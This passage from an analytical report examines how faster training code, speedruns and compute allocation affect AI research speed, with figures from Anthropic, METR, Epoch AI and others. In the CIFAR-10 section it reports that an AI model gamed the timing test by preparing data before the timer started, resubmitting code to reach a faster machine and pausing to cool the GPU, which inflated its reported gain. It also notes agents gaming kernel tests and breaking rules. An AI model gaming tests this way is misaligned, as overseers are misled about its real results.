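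Faster code also reduces the time lost to failures, because failures happen at a certain rate per hour and a shorter run has fewer of them. Suppose a run needs 20 days of training steps and loses 5 days to failures. If the steps become twice as fast, the run needs 10 days of steps and loses about 2.5 to failures, so the whole run also becomes twice as fast. Applying Amdahl's law with the 5 days treated as fixed would wrongly give a speedup of 1.67.

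### Start-up

Start-up time is different, because a job has to start however fast its training code is. Li, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *BootSeer*, timed two starts at ByteDance:

| Stage | Language model, 1,440 machines | Multimodal model, 384 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the program | 21 s | 10 s |
| Building the model and connecting the chips | 41 s | 22 s |
| Loading the checkpoint | 3 min 13 s | 10 min 12 s |
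| Setting up data loading | 18.5 s | 5 min 17 s |

A start-up delay of a few minutes matters little in a run of several weeks, but the delays add up because engineers often stop and restart jobs to fix bugs or change settings. One job on 4,864 GPUs had 26 full starts in 21 hours. On one ByteDance cluster, starting jobs wasted more than 4,700 GPU-hours in one day. Li and colleagues halved start-up time in their tests, mainly by saving installed software for reuse and loading files in parallel.

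Good engineering also reduces the time needed to set up communication among GPUs. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which this took 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs. In the first of ByteDance's two jobs, it took 6.7 seconds for 11,520 GPUs.

Start-up takes up a larger share of the time in shorter jobs. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) breaks down a job that ran for 151.5 minutes on 128 GPUs. Training took 90 minutes, compiling the model 30, initialization 15 and scheduling 6, and most of the remainder was wasted training time. Doubling the training speed would make the whole job only 1.42 times as fast, and even instantaneous training would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

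Research experiments are often short jobs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on the SAKURAONE cluster, which is used to develop language models, small jobs were the most common and used their GPUs poorly for most of their run time, while large jobs kept their GPUs busy. Shorter start-up and better use of GPUs may therefore speed up many experiments more than faster kernels would.

### Reinforcement learning

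In reinforcement learning, the model generates rollouts, other software scores them, and the training code then updates the weights. Generating the rollouts usually takes the most time. Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, measured three workloads at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI. The last two columns below apply Amdahl's law to their figures:

| Model | Rollouts | Training | Sending new weights | Speedup if rollouts are 2× faster | Speedup if training is 2× faster |
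|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | 84% | 14% | 2% | 1.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 31% | 6% | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| Kimi-K2 | 87% | 10% | 3% | 1.77 | 1.05 |

In other measurements, the share of time spent on rollouts varies with the length of the model's answers. Gholipour and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that rollouts took 49% of a step with ordinary answers and 58% with long reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long. Zhou and colleagues measured more than 80% for coding tasks, but only 30 to 40% for some video tasks, where the model reads a lot and writes little.

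The same difference determines which kernels matter. During decoding, a model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the GPU reads the model's weights and the stored results for earlier tokens from memory, and does little arithmetic with each number. Decoding took 85.4% of the time in the programming task that Zhou and colleagues profiled but only 11.7% in the video task. Kernels that read weights and stored results quickly are therefore the most valuable for programming. For video, kernels that process long inputs matter more, along with the training kernels and communication.

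Much of the rollout time is spent waiting, because answers vary greatly in length and many systems don't update the weights until the longest is finished. In one of Moonshot AI's workloads, the last few answers took nearly half of the rollout time, while most of the chips were nearly idle. Qin and colleagues divided long answers into pieces that could move between machines, started with the answers likely to be longest, and guessed several tokens ahead where possible. These changes raised rollout throughput by 44 to 104%.

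Another remedy is to let generation continue during training, so that some rollouts come from slightly outdated weights. This speeds up training through better scheduling rather than faster kernels. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, it cut a run from 52 hours to 34 with about the same accuracy. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a set of open language models, reports that updating the weights without pausing generation made training up to four times as fast on the same hardware.

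When rollouts and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, the slower group limits the speed of the whole run. Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generate rollouts for every one used for training. If rollouts were already the bottleneck and every GPU stayed assigned to the same task, making the training code 10 times faster would not speed up the run. If Reflection could move the spare training GPUs to generation, the same hardware would complete about 1.16 to 1.23 times as many steps. Making generation twice as fast instead, and rebalancing the GPUs, would give 1.66 to 1.73 times as many.

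Rollouts by AI agents also involve running programs, searching the web and waiting for other tools, and faster GPU kernels don't speed up this work. Reflection spread it over more than 20 separate clusters.

### When only the calculation gets faster

The profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows what faster calculation alone can do for a step of ordinary training. The table sets the step's total kernel time at 100 units, keeps communication fixed and assumes that calculation and communication take turns:

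| Part of the step | Before | Calculation 1.25× faster | 2× faster | 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 47.8 | 38.2 | 23.9 | 4.8 |
| Tensor and data communication | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Pipeline communication | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Expert communication | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Other communication | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100.0 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 57.0 |
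| Speedup of the whole step | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.76 |

Even infinitely fast calculation would make the step only 1.92 times as fast. The first speedup is the closest to what the Shenzhen team achieved. Its AI agent, AuraKernel, made the slowest attention kernel 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. The team also combined chains of small operations into single kernels, which made those operations 1.9 to 8.9 times as fast. If the published profiles all describe the same step, these changes together made the calculation about 1.26 times as fast, which would make the whole step about 1.11 times as fast.

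How much faster calculation shortens a training step depends on how much calculation and communication overlap. If communication ran entirely alongside calculation, it would already take longer than calculation, so faster calculation would not shorten the step. But if all the time counted as pipeline communication was spent waiting for other chips to calculate, that time would shrink too, and a tenfold speedup in calculation would make the step 2.5 times as fast.

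The team's complete set of changes raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22%, a 2.93-fold speedup. Besides writing better kernels, the team split the matrices in attention layers across fewer chips, rearranged the pipeline, and scheduled computation for periods when chips had been waiting for the experts' data. AI agents could make changes like these, but they would have to measure and modify the whole training system to find them.

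## Faster training loops for small models, and whether the gains carry over to large ones

A faster training loop only has to produce a model about as good as before, while a faster kernel must give the same output as the old one, apart from rounding. An agent speeding up training can therefore change the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the network's architecture, the order of the data or when training stops. These changes allow much larger speedups than better kernels do, but a change that helps a small model may help a large one less.

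### Faster code and better learning

The time a model takes to train depends on how much arithmetic it needs and how fast the chips do it:

training time = operations needed / operations per second

The speedup of the whole run is therefore the product of two ratios:

speedup = (old operations / new operations) × (new rate / old rate)

Suppose that a new optimizer reaches the same quality with half as much text, and that new kernels process text 20% faster. Training becomes 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times as fast. Kernel work mainly raises the processing rate. If a run uses 40% of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate (an MFU of 40%) and its precision doesn't change, kernel work can speed it up by a factor of at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. For such a run to become 52 times as fast, the new loop would also have to use less than a twentieth of the arithmetic.

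Improvements to a training method are harder to check than code speedups. Researchers can check a faster kernel by comparing its outputs with the original's, number by number, but two training methods produce different weights even when both work. Researchers therefore compare the models by a score such as the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Some tests measure how long training takes to reach a set loss, and others measure the loss after a set time. Either way, a new method can match the old one's score and still produce a model that is worse at something the score doesn't measure.

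### Anthropic's repeated test

Anthropic has given a series of Claude models the same task. Each model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

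The April system card from Anthropic gives the results for two models in between. In July, Anthropic added a harder version that starts from code someone has already optimized and uses a more neutral prompt:

| Model | Speedup over original code | Speedup over optimized code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | not reported |
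| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.5 | 14.2 |

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Mythos 5's average fell from 69.6 to 8.4 on the harder version, which confirms the first point. The published figures also don't separate faster code from better learning.

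Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative. If Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast, then Mythos Preview's code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, however slow the original was. That is a large improvement in 11 months. But the gap between two models can depend on the starting code. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did about equally well on the original code, while on the optimized code Opus 5's speedup was 1.7 times Mythos 5's. Perhaps, after a 70-fold speedup, the easier original code had too little room left for improvement to distinguish the best models.

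The human figure is harder to use because it is the time a person would need to reach a fourfold speedup, not the speedup a person could reach in a month. Anthropic did not run the test on Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card appeared in September.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a language model with about 124 million parameters as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The starting point was Karpathy's 2024 code for training GPT-2 small, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes. Contestants publish their code, so each record builds on the ones before it.

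| Date | Record | Speedup over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 15 |
| Later in 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 31 |
| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | 35 |

The two 2025 times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the June 2026 time comes from Wang (2026), who credits it to a group that uses AI for AI research. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 in the first eight months and by a factor of only about 2.3 in the next 17 months.

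METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 with help from Claude. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the speedup, ideas adapted from existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speedup of 31. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or switching to a new library, contributed a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

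Many early records came from updating old code. The 31-fold speedup took 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year, but part of it came from research that others had published since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. A team whose code already includes those methods can't gain from them again.

In *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, Hans Gundlach examined how much of the speedrun's speedup came from using fewer operations and how much came from running more operations per second. He had Claude and Codex estimate how many training operations each record needed. Nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Some of the reduction came from architecture changes, the largest category in his breakdown.

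The figure is small partly because the starting code already used FlashAttention, fused kernels and PyTorch's compiler. The 1.1 is also a net figure, so if a new optimizer reduced the number of steps but did its own arithmetic less efficiently, it would have hidden part of the gain from better kernels. And the two kinds of gain can overlap. Record 12 gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast attention code. Such a tool can save arithmetic as well as time if it lets the code skip attention between distant tokens.

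Software efficiency probably mattered more before 2024. Training GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 of this drop to cheaper hardware and about 3 to using fewer operations. That leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better use of the chips, though he thinks errors in the inputs could make the true figure anything from negligible to fairly large.

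### From reproducing records to setting them

In June 2025, agents could not reliably reproduce speedups that people had already found in the speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the speed of the next. The benchmark had 19 such tasks and offered hints ranging from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. Agents built on the models R1 and o3-mini usually fell short of the human speedups, even with detailed explanations of the changes.

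Within a year, agents were setting records. METR lists four from late 2025 and early 2026, all by specialized systems and all with a human co-contributor:

| Agent system | Main change |
|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better distribution of work across GPUs and a change to the network's skip connections |
| Locus | A fused kernel for calculating the loss |
| Aster | More efficient memory access in a kernel |
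| Station | A higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training |

Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate. They looked much like recent human contributions, but four cases are too few for a comparison. Nobody has published how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed. METR (2026) later added that reports of such successes are hard to generalize from because people rarely publicize failures.

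*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, publishes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Over two weeks, the company ran Codex and Claude Code on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, so faster kernels don't improve it. The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 runs. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.7, took 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

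The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they often added parts without checking whether the old ones still helped. A round of removing parts and retuning saved Claude about 20 steps, a third of its final lead. Both agents depended on new human ideas, and neither could improve the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop rule-breaking or restart an agent.

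A 2% reduction in steps saves little compared with the 14,000 GPU-hours the search used. The runs averaged about 1.4 GPU-hours each, so the reduction saves about 0.03 GPU-hours per run, and someone would have to train the small model about 500,000 times to recover the compute used in the search. But if the same 2% saving applied to a single million-GPU-hour run, it would save 20,000 GPU-hours.

Karpathy's autoresearch does the same kind of search with less compute. According to Jaber and Jaber, its agent ran about 700 five-minute experiments in two days on one GPU and found 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 attempts. Because the time is fixed, a change can succeed by fitting more training steps into five minutes or by making each step improve the model more. With such short runs, the agent can also keep changes that help only early in training and reject others that take longer to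 help.

### Fable 5 and the CIFAR-10 speedrun

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs. In its speedrun, contestants train a network on one A100 GPU until it classifies 94% of the test images correctly. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. The record was 1.98 seconds.

Fable's best solution took 1.83 seconds, 7.6% less. It trained first on images of 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and finally on the full 32 × 32. Small images contain less information, so the network needed a slightly longer training schedule, but each early step took much less compute. The speedup came from a change in the training method, not from a faster kernel. Researchers had long used the technique on larger images, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. Four of Fable's five attempts included it.

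The other two models considered the same technique but never tested it, and they could not beat the record. Starting from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds, they cut the measured time by about 23%, mainly by shortening the training schedule. But the testers had lengthened that schedule to make sure the starting code reached 94%, so much of the gain came from removing time the testers had added.

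Fable also exploited the test, much as agents have done with kernels. It prepared training data before the timer started, resubmitted identical code to land on a faster machine, and made the program sleep for 60 seconds so that the GPU could cool down first. In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for other changes. Its measured improvement was 22%, but the real improvement was 7.6%, based on 200 reruns of the best solution without these tricks.

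The pause for cooling saved about 9 milliseconds, or half a percent of a two-second run. In a run of several weeks, a cool start would make no measurable difference. Real improvements can also fail to carry over to large runs, because as a run gets shorter, its time depends more on details that hardly affect large ones. Gundlach notes that the NanoGPT speedrun's time includes data loading and kernel warmup, which matter more as the record falls.

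### When a gain depends on scale

A change to a training method can save the same share of compute at every scale, or its benefit can grow or shrink. Ho and colleagues set out the difference in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability. In simplified form, they relate capability to training compute by a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

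A new method that raises the intercept b cuts the compute needed for a given capability by the same factor at every model size. If it instead raises the slope k, that factor grows with scale.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two methods perform equally well with 10^18 operations, about the scale of a speedrun, but the new method's slope is 10% steeper. The new method would need 10^20.73 operations to match the old one at 10^21, a 1.9-fold saving. The saving grows to 3.5-fold at 10^24 and 5.3-fold at 10^26. An agent that tested the methods only at 10^18 operations would find no difference and reject the one that works better at larger scales.

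*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found this pattern in methods introduced between 2012 and 2023. Two changes helped large models much more than small ones. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The second was the move from the "Kaplan" rule for dividing compute between model size and training text to the "Chinchilla" rule, which uses more text. Better algorithms cut the compute needed at the largest scales by a factor in the tens of thousands, but the gains for small models were far smaller.

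This also makes it hard to express progress as a single number, because the number depends on the old method and the scale chosen for comparison. The paper adds that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and the use of such methods.

### Small-model findings that carried over

The best counterexample is Muon, an optimizer that contestants introduced in the third NanoGPT record. It adjusts each matrix of weight updates so that a few directions don't dominate the rest. METR reports that developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's model. The benefits found in cheap experiments on a small model carried over to these larger ones.

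Other speedrun changes seem to carry over at least partly to larger models. On the speedrun's second track, which uses a model with 350 million parameters, most of the improvement came from applying methods developed on the small track. Gundlach also compared training curves at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and found similar gains, though slightly larger ones for the small model. But 1.5 billion parameters is far fewer than current large models use. Reflection's Beam, for example, uses 23.4 billion for each token.

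These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most individual changes save about the same share of compute at every scale, while a few important ones account for much of the total gain at large scale. Gundlach sees no speedrun method that clearly belongs in the second group. Small experiments may therefore be a good way to find many modest savings but not a change as important as the transformer.

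Some improvements work only at one scale. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that certain records use methods that probably won't help larger models. A learning rate tuned for a 77-second run, for instance, may be wrong for one that lasts weeks. Gundlach and colleagues may have missed such cases because they studied methods that had already proved important.

Outside speedruns, agents' findings can also fail to carry over to large models. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23%. But the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models.

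### Estimates of yearly progress

Researchers often summarize better training methods as a yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues put it at about 2.8, which means that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months. Later work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the figure depends on scale:

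| Estimate | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | before 2024 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, about 10^18 operations | 2012–2023 | 1.58 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest scales | 2012–2023 | at least 2.3 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, data held fixed | 2019–2026 | 1.61 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, with gains from data | 2019–2026 | about 2.2 |

The third figure is the yearly rate that gives a 10,000-fold gain over 11 years, where 10,000 is the bottom of the range in the tens of thousands. Gundlach spreads the speedrun's gain over the seven years since GPT-2 because the early records used research from that whole period.

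The last figure includes an extra factor of roughly 10 for better training text and better use of it. Gundlach bases this factor partly on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage. The newer text may simply resemble that test more closely. The original GPT-2 may also have been trained on the same text many times, in which case some of the gain came from avoiding repetition rather than from better text.

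The close agreement between 1.58 and 1.61 is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the period both analyses cover, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun methods are too specialized for the benchmark and that the experiments missed some real improvements. METR also cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill that finds a similar yearly rate for savings in arithmetic. But Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707 times since 2019 on fixed hardware, including faster code and lower precision, while Gundlach estimates that costs fell by a factor of about 75.

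In 2024, Ho and colleagues considered whether new methods helped more at larger scales. They fitted models in which the benefits of extra parameters and data changed over time, but the estimated changes were tiny. One such model predicted unseen data no better than models that assumed no algorithmic progress. They concluded that the effect was negligible and left it out of their main estimate. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they ran experiments with the methods instead of inferring their effects from published results.

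The disagreement matters for forecasts of what faster research would achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past algorithmic progress has helped more at large scales. It therefore rejects the usual model, in which capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, so that doubling either has the same effect.

It also considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, a company whose agents found years' worth of improvements in a few months would have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit. Savings that apply equally at every scale, as many of the speedrun's seem to, would help immediately.

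## How AI companies divide their research compute, and what cheaper runs buy

A speedup helps an AI company more when more of its runs use the faster code. Research compute is all the computing power that goes into developing models. Only a small part of this compute goes to its best-known use, the final training runs that produce released models.

### The share that goes to final training runs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $480 million of that, or 9.6%, went to final training runs.

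The $5 billion comes from figures that OpenAI showed investors and journalists later reported. The figures included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make the full research cost for 2024 $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would be 8%. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures include a forecast for the last three months of the year.

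Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs too. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give about $390 million, so this one model probably accounts for most of the $480 million. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three highest gives $1.19 billion, or 24% of the research budget. All three values are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the 9.6% is still a rough figure.

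For most other models, the cost comes from the amount of arithmetic in the training run:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For example, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours on GPUs with a peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second, at an MFU of 25%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million. Halving the MFU would double that cost.

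In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied this method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between paying for compute and releasing a model. They didn't know the MFU or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

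| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. This estimate is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its research figure leaves out hardware the company runs itself.

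At all three companies, most of the spending went to something other than final runs. A company behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because it can copy methods others have tested. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to tell.

### What the rest pays for

Denain and Wu say AI companies use research compute for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models they never release. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute each use takes. Testing whether a method still works at larger scale is one of the expensive parts, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

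These tests are also using more compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the improvements that took significant resources, the estimated compute doubled each year.

These are shares of spending. Experiments use GPUs less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

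Newer figures mostly divide compute between research and service to customers:

| Company and year | Research | Service to customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The 2025 row for OpenAI combines a total of $16.3 billion from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) with the roughly even split in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative, because they rely on press reports of the company's accounts.

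Anthropic has since published figures for the week of July 13, 2026. AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure is broken down into final runs and experiments.

More detail may be slow to appear because companies treat it as secret. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

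Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and regularly publish how they divide their compute. But their main category, capabilities research, would include both experiments and the training of more capable models, so even these figures would not show what share goes to final training runs.

### How much of the budget a speedup reaches

Some speedups help only one run. For example, a kernel tuned for the matrix shapes in a final run may not speed up an experiment with a smaller model. Other speedups, such as a better attention algorithm or a faster way to load checkpoints, improve code that nearly every job uses.

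The table applies the same speedups to OpenAI's final runs and to its whole research budget in 2024. Each speedup is how much faster a complete job runs, which may be less than the speedup of the kernel alone.

| Speedup of each job | Saving if only final runs benefit | Saving if all research jobs benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | $5 million (0.1% of the budget) | $50 million (1%) |
| 1.10 | $44 million (0.9%) | $455 million (9%) |
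| 2 | $240 million (4.8%) | $2.5 billion (50%) |
| No limit | $480 million (9.6%) | $5 billion (100%) |

A 1.10-fold speedup in shared code would save almost as much as the final runs cost. Making those runs free would save only 9.6% of the budget, enough for about 1.11 times as much research. One tuned kernel would save even less, because the $480 million spent on final runs covers several models with different shapes.

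The last column is also too optimistic. Suppose half the money for experiments is spent on idle GPUs, failed jobs and start-up time, which faster training code doesn't reduce. The 1.10-fold speedup would then save about $250 million, or 5% of the budget, which is still nearly six times the saving from the final runs alone.

Using several kinds of chip further limits how much of a company's work one kernel can speed up. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has spent years building software that decides which job runs on which chip. A kernel written for one of these four kinds of chip helps on the others only after a person or an AI agent rewrites it.

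Speeding up a final run saves time as well as money. If GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days, a run 1.10 times as fast would have finished 8 to 15 days sooner. Those days may matter more than the money when the rest of a release can't go ahead until the model is trained.

The balance could also change as researchers use more AI agents. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports this growth among OpenAI's researchers, with their use valued at the prices customers pay. As agents take up more of the research budget, faster serving kernels will affect a larger share of it.

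### What a company can do with the saving

Suppose a team has 1,000 GPUs, and each of its experiments occupies all of them for 10 days. New code then makes training twice as fast. If the work divides evenly among the GPUs, the team has four simple choices:

| Use of the saving | What happens in 10 days | Wait for one result |
|---|---|---|
| The same experiments, sooner | Two experiments, one after the other | 5 days |
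| More experiments in parallel | Two experiments at once, on 500 GPUs each | 10 days |
| Larger experiments | One experiment with twice as much training | 10 days |
| More service to customers | One experiment on 500 GPUs, while the other 500 serve customers | 10 days |

Only the first choice shortens the wait for a given result. Parallel experiments can still lead to a discovery sooner if the team has several promising ideas and doesn't know which will work.

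Researchers can use faster code to run larger experiments, as Gustafson's law describes, and so may find early on a method that helps only at large scale. But Barnett found that the compute behind major improvements doubled every year, and if that continues, a twofold speedup covers only one year of growth.

Serving more customers doesn't speed up experiments directly, but it brings in revenue. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, a little over two dollars for each dollar of compute. This is an average, so extra capacity might earn less, particularly if demand is already met. The revenue can pay for more research compute later. At OpenAI, the research share of compute fell from about 74% to about 50% in a year, but spending on research compute rose by more than half.

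### Why parallel experiments can't replace a chain

Suppose a line of research needs six experiments of 10 days each, and each result decides what the next experiment should be. The experiments take 60 days in total. Making training twice as fast cuts that to 30 days, but doubling the number of experiments that can run at once saves no time, because each experiment can't be designed until the previous one finishes.

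If an experiment can only come out yes or no, and a team knows what it would try next in either case, it can run the experiment and both possible follow-ups at the same time. Three parallel runs then cover two steps, and the chain takes 30 days. But covering all six steps at once would take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 runs, and 57 of them would be unnecessary. If each result could lead to ten different follow-ups, even two steps would take 11 runs. Running follow-ups in advance also fails when a result is a surprise, and surprising results are often the most useful.

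When attempts are independent, running them in parallel shortens the search for an improvement. In Karpathy's autoresearch, about one attempt in 35 improved the training script, and each run lasted five minutes. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an agent using one GPU needs an average of 175 minutes of running time to find an improvement. Two GPUs trying different ideas cut that to about 89 minutes, almost as much as doubling the speed of each run would. Thirty-five GPUs cut it to about 8 minutes, which is 22 times faster than one GPU.

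But the project's 20 improvements built on one another. If the agent had to find them one at a time, it would need at least 20 five-minute runs in a row, or 100 minutes, however many GPUs it had. Training code that did the same work in 30 seconds would cut this minimum to 10 minutes. Neither figure includes the time the agent needs to think and write code.

The steps of a training run must happen in order, because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. More chips can shorten a step by dividing its work, but communication takes up a larger share of the time as the pieces get smaller. Faster code can therefore sometimes shorten a run when adding more chips of the same kind could not.

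Parallel runs also need people or agents to propose ideas and interpret the results. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute without researchers "has nothing worth running". Economists use a production function to describe how much each input depends on the other.

### Is each percent valuable when compute is scarce?

When a company can't buy all the compute it wants, the compute it saves is worth more than its market price, because the company couldn't immediately buy the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply was tight in the first half of the year and that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30%. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that its suppliers, who are also its competitors, might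 put their own needs first.

Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, 1% of the spending is about $400 million a year. New kernels can also go into use as soon as they pass their tests, without the buildings and power that new chips need.

Compute may not stay scarce, however. A headline published alongside The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports unsold NVIDIA servers and falling rental rates.

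The main objection is that companies add far more compute by getting more chips than by tuning kernels. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs with the same total peak rate. By this measure, OpenAI went from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Worldwide capacity grew more slowly, by 2.6 times in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

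A speedup can be converted into an equivalent period of chip growth. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and a speedup applies to all of it, then:

equivalent days = 365 × ln(speedup) / ln(g)

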